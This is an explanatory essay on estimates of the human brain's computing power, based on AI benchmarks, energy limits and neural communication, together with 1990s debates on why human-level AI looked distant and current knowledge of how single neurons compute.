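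### Speech, translation and picture recognition

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler estimated the brain's computing power from the needs of programs that could do other human tasks. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people and needed roughly 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that the same task uses more than 0.1% of a person's brain activity, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. Drexler assumed that this task uses 1% of the brain, which gave him 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He concluded, as AI Impacts quotes him, that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

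Drexler's conclusion leaves a wide margin for error in the percentages. To imply 10^15 FLOP/s, understanding speech would have to occupy only a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons, and translation only a ten-thousandth, or 8.6 million neurons. The premise that the program and the brain do the same task is harder to defend. Someone who listens to a sentence also takes in its meaning, recognises the speaker and notices the tone of voice, and the brain activity that Drexler assigns to transcription may include all of that. The translation system had also only "reportedly" approached the quality of human translators. Kurzweil had made a similar comparison in 2005, using software that locates sounds. The software needed 10^11 calculations per second for a task that he assigned to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^14 for the whole brain.

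Carlsmith tried the method on image classifiers and showed how much he had to guess. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the five labels it ranks highest include the right one 95% of the time, which is about as good as a person does. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them at this task takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

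Recordings give the comparison some support. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained only to classify images could account for about half of the explainable variation in the spiking of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. But much of those neurons' activity has no clear connection with the image. The image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons, and in those it accounted for about 28% on average. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

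To scale 10^10 FLOP/s up to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to choose two numbers. One was the share of the visual cortex's capacity used to recognise images as the classifier does. The other was how much more computation the classifier would need to match a person fully, since people know far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unusual pictures. He assumed that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and V1 alone 0.3% to 3%.

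| Case | Part of the brain doing the task | Share of the brain's neurons | Extra computation for human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, for example, 10^10 FLOP/s times 100 is 10^12, and dividing by 0.1% gives 10^15.

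Carlsmith calls the two numbers very made-up, and doubts that the first means anything precise. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. It seems safe to answer "at least a millionth", but the question may have no answer. The estimate also depends on the choice of program. EfficientDet-D7, which locates objects in a picture as well as classifying them, needs about 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Still, to get a total much above 10^17, one has to assume that the classifier does only a thousandth of the work of a program that could replace just 1% of V1. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his range from counting synapses and spikes is not far too low.

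### Limits from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If every operation uses at least a certain amount of energy, dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, whatever the operations are for. Carlsmith calls this the limit method.

Merkle's 1989 version used the energy of a nerve impulse. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. At each jump, the membrane discharges and then has to charge up again, like a capacitor. Merkle estimated the capacitance of one gap and the insulated stretch next to it at 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the effective voltage at 0.11 volts. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage:

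½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre

He estimated that the brain uses 25 watts and rounded this down to 10, because some of the energy does not go to computing. Ten watts could power at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle estimated the distance between synapses. He reasoned that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse takes about a millisecond to pass on a signal, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, while travelling perhaps 100 millimetres through the brain. At one synapse per millimetre, his estimate comes to 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

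This step is the weakest in the calculation because it follows a single path from neuron to neuron, whereas an axon branches and reaches many other neurons. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses would need one to ten metres of axon. If synapses are closer together, the same energy carries spikes to more of them. Merkle also left out the energy that synapses themselves use, and including it would lower the total. His result, which counts events at synapses rather than FLOP, lies above Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, as an upper limit should.

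Replacing the energy used by a nerve impulse with the minimum that physics allows gives a more general limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. It gives a lower ceiling than some other physical limits, which are far too loose to help. In 2000, for example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, in conditions resembling a thermonuclear explosion.

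A computer erases information when its new state no longer shows what the old one was. If it adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from the 8 whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. After such a step, the computer has fewer possible states than before, so its entropy has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, and the computer therefore has to give off heat. The minimum per bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

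1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

and 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

The conversion to FLOP depends on how many bits each operation erases. If a FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives about 10^21 FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 FLOP/s for multiplication circuits like those built today. The second figure corresponds to roughly 700 erasures per operation.

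These limits apply to a computer that runs on as much power as the brain. They limit what it takes to match a brain only if a computer can do the brain's work with no more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases. Physics does not guarantee this. For example, a product of two primes has only those two prime factors, and multiplying them gives the product back, so a machine could in principle find the factors without erasing anything, even though the search takes an enormous number of operations. Most physicists and computer scientists who have studied such reversible computing think it can carry out any computation with very few erasures, although there is some dispute. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

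Others whom Carlsmith asked thought the assumption holds with several orders of magnitude to spare, and the brain's energy use suggests why. Lennie estimates that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, each of which supplies about 20 kT of energy, enough for some 29 erasures at the physical minimum. One spike therefore uses as much energy as 7 × 10^10 such erasures. Divided among 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, that is 7 million to 70 million erasures for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The bound of 7 × 10^21 could be too low only if a computer needed millions of FLOP to do the work of one spike arriving at one synapse, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for this. Even the bound of 10^19, for present multiplication circuits, would leave room for 10,000 FLOP or more per arrival.

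Carlsmith puts the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. This bound does not apply to simulating the brain's biology, just as a pocket calculator's small battery does not limit the computing power needed to simulate its atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 10^22 and 10^25 for detailed emulation can therefore be correct even though they exceed what Landauer's principle would allow a 20-watt computer.

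### Messages between neurons

The communication method starts from the signals sent within the brain. Counting these signals is easier than saying what the brain computes with them. A large computer spends much of its time and energy moving data, and the brain may too. AI Impacts estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to sending signals along axons, which also make up a substantial part of its mass.

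AI Impacts estimated communication within the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test for supercomputers. In the test, a computer starts at one point in a large random network and follows every link, or edge, outward until it has reached all the other points. Its score is the number of links it follows each second. The brain's neurons and synapses also form a network, and a spike crossing a synapse is a bit like the search following a link. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia had the best score of any computer, 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is just above the bottom of the range estimated for the brain.

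The comparison assumes that the test networks are similar enough to the brain's. The largest had about 2 × 10^12 points, twenty times the number of neurons in a brain, but each point had only 32 links on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts expected these differences to matter little, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links. Random networks should be hard to search, and a computer could follow the brain's connections more easily if more of them are short-range, as seems likely. The estimate leaves out any communication inside a neuron.

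This is the same calculation as in the last section, synapses times firing rate, with one operation per event. If the firing rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor. AI Impacts nevertheless regards the result as fairly independent of estimates based on computation. The communication method does add a different requirement, that a computer simulating every connection and spike must pass at least this many messages per second, however much arithmetic it does with them.

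AI Impacts also converted TEPS to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers scored 1 to 2 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion. Dividing the brain's TEPS range by that median gives 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At 1.9 billion edges per 10^12 FLOP, a supercomputer has about 500 FLOP available for each edge it follows. Applying this ratio to the brain allows 500 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. That number reflects how much arithmetic engineers had built into supercomputers by about 2014, not anything about neurons. John Gustafson, a director at Intel's research laboratories, complained that manufacturers had made floating-point arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted performance on most applications any more. If they had spent the money on faster links instead, the same method would have given a lower FLOP/s estimate for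 the brain. AI Impacts says that it did not investigate whether the ratio in brains is similar.

Carlsmith discusses communication only briefly and gives no total of his own. Several of the experts he consulted thought that a neuron must perform a fairly simple computation because so few bits pass in and out of it. He estimates that a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, and supposes for the sake of argument that it sends about 10. He thinks the argument may well be good, but he could not work out how to get from bits to FLOP. A small input can require a great deal of computation. For example, RSA-240, a number set as a factoring challenge, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons do not appear to factor large numbers, but that judgement cannot be derived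 from the number of bits they receive and send.

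## Why human-level machines looked distant in 1996

These methods estimate how fast a computer would need to be, but they don't provide a program for it to run. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, or 1.5% of Moravec's figure for the brain. At the growth rates of the time, computers would close that gap within a decade. Many people nevertheless thought human-level machines were much further away, because nobody understood how the brain works.

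Ignorance of the brain can support two independent conclusions. One is that nobody knows how fast the machine has to be, so the estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and the forecasts by decades. The other is that nobody could write the program however fast the machine was, which would make the estimates almost irrelevant.

### What people wrote at the time

In August 1996, members of an internet mailing list were discussing uploading, which means moving a person's mind to a computer by copying the brain. Eric Watt Forste wrote that techniques for building brain-like hardware were advancing much faster than the understanding of the brain. Sandberg agreed, estimating that processor power doubled every 18 months and medical knowledge every five years, though he thought knowledge of the brain was growing faster than most medical knowledge. At those rates, ten years would multiply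 processor power by about 100 and medical knowledge by four. Eugene Leitl (1996), who quoted both messages in his reply, objected that clock speed and manufacturers' MIPS ratings were not proper measures of processor power. The figure for knowledge is even harder to interpret, since neuroscientists could publish four times as many facts about the cortex and still not know what it computes.

David Waltz, who ran computer science research at the NEC Research Institute, thought AI's "ultimate promises" were decades away and would take advances in both knowledge and technology. His short essay *Artificial Intelligence* (1996) also listed recent successes. A computer from Carnegie Mellon University had driven a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego, and a program at Argonne National Laboratories had proved a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Waltz included an understanding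 of human intelligence among AI's ultimate goals, but he did not single out the brain as the obstacle. He was also arguing for federal research funding, which gave him a reason to present the field as successful but unfinished.

Others paid little attention to what neuroscientists knew. In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes as an extrapolation from hardware. The opening, as Laurel Papworth (2005) quoted it, needs only the current speed of computers, how long that speed takes to double, and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. In a calculation like this, ignorance of the brain can make the estimate of its processing power wrong but cannot prevent a human-level machine from being built.

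### Uncertainty about the required power

Understanding how the brain works might have greatly reduced the computing power required. Bostrom estimated that simulating every neuron separately would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and wrote that too little was known about the neocortex to write a program as efficient as Moravec assumed. He also recognized that this understanding might come too late to help, because if researchers had to simulate a whole brain before they could design such a program, they would already have a human-level machine.

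Better knowledge could also have raised the requirement. A 1999 mailing-list post titled *Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence* pointed out that much of the brain's computing might take place in the dendrites, where incoming signals may be multiplied as well as added. A count of one operation per signal would miss this. The post also noted that the brain's memory might be highly redundant, in which case a machine with reliable parts would need far less memory.

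Some gaps in knowledge about the brain did not affect estimates of the computing power required. In January 1997, two members of the uploading list argued about how the brain stores memories. One had estimated the computing power needed to simulate neurons well enough to reproduce their activity, and the other replied that memories are spread over many synapses. Sandberg (1997) pointed out that this did not change the estimate, because a simulation that reproduces what all the neurons do will include the memories, whether or not anyone knows where they are.

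People were largely guessing at how far a simulation could be simplified. In the same post, Sandberg wrote that replacing 100 synapses with one equivalent synapse was probably impossible in practice. Two months later, another member observed that more complicated neurons would be harder to figure out and take more data to store. Sandberg was more hopeful this time. He had worked with a programmer of graphics demonstrations for the Amiga, a home computer, and had seen how far a clever program can be compressed once the basic algorithm is right. He expected people to find ways to shrink a simulated brain after they got one working.

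Specialists disagreed widely about how much computing power a mind would need. In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, which built some of the fastest computers of the time, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people usually assume, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

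At the 60% annual growth that Bell and Gray assumed, it would take about 34 years to cover the seven orders of magnitude between the most optimistic and most pessimistic groups' estimates. Vinge thought human-level machines might never arrive if the pessimists were right. Chips were becoming more complicated to design, and he expected hardware progress to level off unless machines could take over more of the design work. Computers might stop improving before they were able to do that work.

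The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff gave the best-known argument for computation inside the neuron. They proposed that the microtubules in neurons can hold coherent quantum states, in which many particles behave as one quantum system, and that the brain uses these states for its most advanced thinking. If microtubules do compute, counting spikes and synapses leaves out most of the brain's computation. The higher reported version of Tuszynski's estimate, 10^28 FLOP/s, is 10^17 FLOP/s per neuron, as much as Bostrom allowed for the whole brain.

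Penrose himself argued that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce, so no amount of ordinary computing power would be enough. Bostrom (1997) called the quantum proposal "highly implausible" and left it out of his calculation without arguing the point. Moravec replied to Hughes that the retina estimate already includes whatever microtubules contribute. That does not answer Penrose, who could say that the brain needs new physics for understanding but not for detecting edges.

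### Whether speed or ideas were missing

Waltz had discussed the missing program at greater length before his 1996 essay, in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote for the 1988 Daedalus issue *Artificial Intelligence* while working at Thinking Machines. He wrote that there was no suitable science of cognition, and that almost every aspect of intelligence, including perception, memory, reasoning and attention, was "still mysterious". He also thought researchers lacked a science of knowledge. A machine might easily absorb encyclopedias, but people also rely on an understanding of the physical and social world, much of it inborn or acquired through inborn habits of attention, and nobody knew how to build that into a machine.

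Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part. For $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers, a buyer could get five of his company's Connection Machines, with a combined speed of 1.8 × 10^13 bits per second. Based on an estimate by the mathematician Jack Schwartz in the same issue, Waltz took the brain to be four million times as fast. The American defence research agency DARPA was aiming for a thousandfold improvement every ten years. At that rate, he calculated, a $20 million machine would match the brain's speed by 2012.

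Memory would take a little longer. Schwartz estimated the brain's memory at 4 × 10^16 bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion at the prices of the time. The price had been falling tenfold every five years, so the millionfold drop needed to bring the cost down to $20 million would take 30 years. Waltz therefore put the complete machine at 2017.

Waltz thought the software would take until "well beyond 2017", because people first had to work out how the mind is organised, gather the knowledge it needs and engineer the whole system. In his Daedalus essay, he estimated that a machine with brain-level hardware and a suitable initial structure might need twenty years to learn what an adult knows. He set no date for finding that structure, and expected to need more than one such lengthy experiment. AI Impacts summarises his forecast as human-level hardware in 2017 and perhaps another twenty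 years for human-level AI, which leaves out the time needed to find the structure. If the structure had been ready in 2017, a twenty-year education would have produced an adult-level machine in 2037 at the earliest.

Waltz's forecast shows that the hardware estimate matters little if the program is the real obstacle. Moravec allows one byte per synapse, which puts the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, 1/400 of Schwartz's figure. On Waltz's price trend, that much memory would become affordable in 2004, 13 years earlier, but understanding the mind would take just as long.

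Vinge also expected the hardware to come first, but he thought it would help people find the program. *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that writing the software would involve many false starts and experiments, so researchers would probably succeed only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. With spare computing power, they could test an idea in a day instead of a month and run programs that used the hardware inefficiently.

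Moravec made the strongest case that progress depended on computing power. He opened his paper by arguing that the performance of AI programs improves at the same pace as the hardware researchers can get, and he used the history of the field as evidence. In a 1997 passage that Bostrom quotes, he wrote that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for several decades because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. They used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. The power available to them started to rise only in the 1990s, when they were already working on personal computers. It reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and more than 100 by 1997, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

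A machine with 1 MIPS has a hundred-millionth of the power that Moravec attributed to the brain, so its failure to think like a person is little evidence about whether AI is possible. It is harder to show that faster machines caused the successes of the 1990s, since researchers had also had thirty years to improve their methods. Waltz (1999), in *The Importance of Importance*, offered some evidence from speech recognition that they did. He saw few ideas in the practical systems of the day that researchers hadn't known in the 1970s, apart from some important exceptions such as hidden Markov models, a statistical method for working out which sounds or words lie behind a recording. He gave most of the credit to faster computers. But recognising speech is a narrow task for which researchers already had workable methods. In his 1988 essay, which was about general intelligence, Waltz blamed slow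 progress partly on the wrong kind of program.

Unlike Moravec, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought computers were already fast enough and that the ideas were missing. Waltz's Daedalus essay describes a problem McCarthy identified that a faster machine might not solve. If a program contains the rule that birds can fly, its programmers have to add exceptions for penguins, ostriches, dead birds, birds with pinioned wings, and a bird with its feet set in cement. A faster computer can check more exceptions, but programmers still can't list them all.

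If computers had lacked only speed, somebody should have been able to write a program that thought as well as a person but more slowly. By Moravec's estimate, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed a little over an hour for each minute of human thought. People would have paid for such a machine, if only to show that it was possible, but nobody knew how to program one, which supports McCarthy's view.

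The argument is weaker if the machine has to learn. A computer that takes an hour over a minute's thought would need about 1,200 years to go through a twenty-year education. Researchers could not have tested even a correct theory of learning on such a machine, so slow hardware could have kept them from finding the right ideas. Vinge called the idea of a human-level mind running slowly on weaker hardware far-fetched, because he expected the software to require so much trial and error.

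### Ways round the missing explanation

By 1996, people had already proposed several ways to get a human-level program without working out how the brain does its job and writing that down. Ignorance of the brain would stop people from writing such a program only if they had to copy how the brain works.

The oldest approach was to study the task instead of the brain. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and that it doesn't matter whether the machine doing it is made of neurons or transistors. If so, an engineer who found good rules would not need neuroscience. Waltz learned this view as a student in the late 1960s but had given up on it by 1988. Such programs search through possible actions, and he could not see how they would cope with the vast number of choices in everyday life. He also thought words and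 similar symbols were too coarse to describe much of what people perceive.

Anya Hurlbert and Tomaso Poggio, who worked on machine vision at MIT, defended a more careful version in the same issue of Daedalus. They first stated exactly what information a visual system receives and what it has to produce, then looked for a computation that turns one into the other. The properties of light, the eye and the objects in view limit which computations can work, and researchers can study these properties without knowing how neurons process the image. Engineers could write a program such as Moravec's edge detector this way.

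According to a story the vision researchers Hurlbert and Poggio repeat, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once expected a student to spend a single summer getting a computer to report what was in view of an attached camera. Twenty years later, a research field was still working on the problem. People had underestimated how hard vision was because they see without effort, and they could not describe how they did it. Hurlbert and Poggio thought AI was much closer to replacing physicians and lawyers than gardeners and cooks.

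Moravec had offered a more general reason for optimism in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Intelligence had evolved independently in two major branches of the animal kingdom, which suggested to him that it is easier to construct than people often assume. If it evolved twice, there may be many designs that work, and engineers would not have to rediscover the human one. But the animals in both branches use neurons, so their example shows only that more than one arrangement of neurons can be intelligent, not whether something quite different could be.

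Learning offered a more promising alternative, because the programmers would not have to understand the finished program. Waltz also wanted it because an intelligent program would be larger than anything people had written before, and a bigger team would not solve that problem. Frederick Brooks, who managed the writing of a large operating system at IBM, had concluded that adding people does not speed up a software project, and Waltz put the best team size at about five. If so small a team could not write the program by hand, the machine would have to acquire much of its structure from experience.

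Some programs could already learn in this way. In a neural network, many simple units pass signals to one another over connections of adjustable strength. NETtalk, one of Waltz's examples, started with random strengths. Its makers trained it repeatedly on the pronunciations of 4,500 words, adjusting the connections to bring its output closer to the right answer. It learned to pronounce new English words fairly well without anyone having to write down the rules of English pronunciation.

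Waltz doubted that the same method could produce a whole mind. When a machine is occasionally rewarded or punished, it has to work out which of perhaps trillions of elements were responsible. This is manageable if the reward comes at once, but much harder if it comes long after the action that earned it. He also believed that too much of the mind is present from birth for learning alone to produce it. Two-month-old infants show surprise when one object appears to pass through another, and horses can walk and avoid obstacles within minutes of birth. He concluded that a machine would need a lot of built-in organisation before it could start to learn, and nobody knew how closely this had to resemble the brain's.

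Whether learning could replace an understanding of the brain therefore depended on how much of the brain's organisation is inborn. Bostrom, who made the most detailed argument of the period, thought the amount might be quite small. He wrote that if hand-coding projects like CYC, whose staff had been typing in facts and rules for over a decade, were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to think that AI would never succeed. He proposed giving a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, then letting it learn as a child does, with cameras and microphones for senses and robot limbs to act with.

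Most of Bostrom's evidence came from the neocortex. He inferred that it starts out as a general-purpose learning system and that most of its specialised parts develop through experience. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People who had been blind since early life used their visual cortex to read Braille. Young children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over. The cortex also looks much the same from one region to another and even from species to species. The brain grew from that of an ape-like ancestor to ours in a fairly short time, so evolution cannot have added many detailed instructions.

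He admitted that some older regions of the brain cannot be replaced like this. People who lose the hippocampus, for example, can no longer learn new facts. He also considered whales and dolphins, some of which have a larger cortex than humans but no comparable language. He suggested that a simple difference, such as a human drive to learn about abstract relationships, might explain this, but he had no evidence for it.

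The experiments on the cortex support Bostrom's claim that different regions can take over one another's functions. They are weaker evidence that the regions' common design is simple, and they do not reveal what that design is. For example, they show that a ferret's auditory cortex can learn to process images, but not how it learns. Bostrom accepted that neuroscientists did not yet know what structure a newborn brain has or how much of it a machine would need. He made what he called a wild guess that they would know enough in about fifteen years, because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and better electrodes, scanners and drugs were on the way.

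Bostrom also thought the brain probably uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three. One is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together. He preferred this to backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial networks. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the connections to find how each should change to reduce the error. He considered it unsuitable for large networks because training time rose steeply beyond a few thousand neurons. It also needed a correct answer for every output and did not resemble learning in the brain.

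Engineers later used backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections. Their success undermines the claim, which even Bostrom had partly accepted, that a machine must learn as the brain does. It also shows that people who hoped to avoid neuroscience in the 1990s could be right that this was possible but wrong about which method would work.

Copying the brain neuron by neuron was another way to manage without an explanation of how the whole brain works. Chris Hind (1996) replied to a message that compared this to painting by numbers. Its writer proposed replacing each neuron with something smaller and faster, which would require a good understanding of neurons but not of the brain. The writer thought that designing a better mind would be far harder and might take 100,000 years of research, but expected the copied minds to run a billion times faster than ours and so finish the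 work in about an hour.

The one-hour figure follows from the assumed speed, but running a mind a billion times faster takes a billion times the computing power. Even by Moravec's low estimate, one such mind would need 10^23 instructions per second, and a neuron-by-neuron copy would probably need much more.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson worked out the economic effects of copying human minds without understanding how they work. He considered a future with these copies but no other human-level AI. Human intelligence would still be in demand, so most people would keep working for much of their lives, and most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work. Such a society could have computers running many human minds even though nobody knew how to write an intelligent program.

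In a 2000 message, Hanson wrote that the whole point of uploading was to transfer the brain's software without understanding how it works. The simplest version would be to learn how each type of neuron behaves, then scan a brain to find which types it contains and how they connect. The reply, headed *Re: Neuron Computational Requirements?*, pointed out that neuroscientists were still some way from a complete list of neuron types.

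## What was unknown about neural function in 1996 and what is known now

In the mid-1990s, neuroscientists lacked a complete list of neuron types. They also disagreed about how a neuron's spikes carry information, how much computing a single neuron does, how synapses store what the brain learns, and whether cells other than neurons take part. Each disagreement affects estimates of how many operations a computer needs for every neuron or spike. Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and based his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s on the answers he found most plausible.

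### Firing rates or spike times

Suppose a neuron fires ten times in a tenth of a second. If the brain uses a rate code, only the number of spikes matters. If it uses a timing code, ten evenly spaced spikes can mean something different from ten spikes in two bursts.

Experiments in the 1990s supported both views. When researchers show an animal the same image many times, a neuron in its cortex usually fires at different moments each time. Shadlen and Newsome argued in 1998 that such irregular timing could carry little information. But in 1995 Mainen and Sejnowski had repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into single neurons from rat cortex, and the spikes came at almost the same moments each time. A neuron can evidently fire with precise timing, so its irregular firing in a living animal may reflect changes in its own state or in other inputs that the experimenter does not control.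 Romain Brette made this point in a 2015 review, where he still called the question unsettled.

There are now clear examples of each code. An owl locates a sound by the difference between when it reaches each ear, and neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds. Hochberg and colleagues (2012) enabled two paralysed people to move a robotic arm with a device that roughly counted spikes in their motor cortex over windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds.

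A simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) suggests that the brain as a whole cannot depend on the exact time of every spike. They changed one spike out of millions in a simulated network, and within half a second the firing pattern was completely different. Random chemical events shift spikes in a real brain all the time without disrupting a person's thinking. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, but not all.

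The answer affects how often a program has to work out whether a neuron fires. Izhikevich's neuron model takes 13 operations per step. For 10^11 neurons, it needs about 10^14 FLOP/s with steps of 10 milliseconds, 10^15 with steps of one millisecond, and 10^17 with steps of ten microseconds, the precision of the owl's hearing. The time resolution can therefore change this part of the estimate by a factor of 1,000. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods of calculation, some simulated networks need steps of one microsecond to synchronise correctly, which would raise the estimate by another factor of ten. Probably few circuits need steps that short. Chris Eliasmith's simulations, which can recognise written digits and continue a sequence of them, typically use one-millisecond steps.

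A rate code could also make the estimate much lower. At an average of one spike a second, it takes several seconds to measure a single neuron's rate, but people recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. A rate code would therefore usually have to work across a group of neurons, and a program might then track the group instead of each neuron. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If that holds throughout the brain, the requirement could fall well below 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not work out how far, but he put the subject at the top of his list for further study.

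Some neurons signal without spikes. Certain cells in early sensory systems, for instance, release transmitter continuously, in amounts that follow their voltage. Later experiments, mostly on tissue in a dish, showed that the shape of a spike and the voltage before it can also affect how much transmitter a spiking neuron releases. A program that included this would have to multiply by the size of each signal as well as add it, so it would need two basic operations per spike instead of one. It is unclear how many neurons in a living brain work this way.

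### What one neuron computes

In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum is large enough. By the 1990s many researchers suspected that real neurons do more, as the range of opinions at Vinge's 1992 workshop showed. Two inputs that arrive close together on the same dendrite can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Dendrites can also produce spikes of their own, and spikes from the cell body can travel back into them.

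Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from the dendrites of freely moving rats and found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies while the animals slept and ten times as often while they explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so they presumably benefit the brain. It is hard to find out how, because nobody can record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Some of the effects researchers have produced in a dish require particular patterns of input, and nobody knows how often those patterns occur in a living animal.

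Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the project, argued that computation in the dendrites need not add much to the total computation required. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 operations, and deciding whether the sum is large enough takes perhaps ten more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own ten-operation rule, such as ignoring any sum below a threshold, the cell body then combines the ten results and applies its rule, and the total is only 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branching points than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

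This reasoning applies to a program that processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's own estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 inputs delivers one spike a second, the neuron receives one spike per millisecond, and processing it takes one addition. If a hundred branches each applied a ten-operation rule every millisecond, that would take 1,000 operations, a thousand times as many. For the whole brain, that comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range. A program might avoid most of these operations by skipping branches that have received no spikes.

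Several of the specialists Carlsmith consulted thought that modelling a handful of branches per neuron would be enough, and some modelling supports them. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used simpler models to predict the firing of a detailed simulated neuron. A model that only summed the inputs and applied one rule explained 82% of the variation, and a model with an extra layer for the branches explained 94%. A simple model may also be enough for a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body seem to use complicated biophysics to take logarithms, add and multiply. A computer could do that arithmetic directly without simulating the biophysics, but only if its programmers knew what the neuron was for. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas was less confident, and told Carlsmith that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude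 more computation than a simple sum.

### One neuron as a deep network

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They circulated their results in 2019 and 2020 and published them in the journal *Neuron* in 2021.

The researchers started from an existing computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex. The model reproduced in detail the branches and ion channels of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the input spikes alone. These networks have several layers of simple units, and each layer processes the output of the one before.

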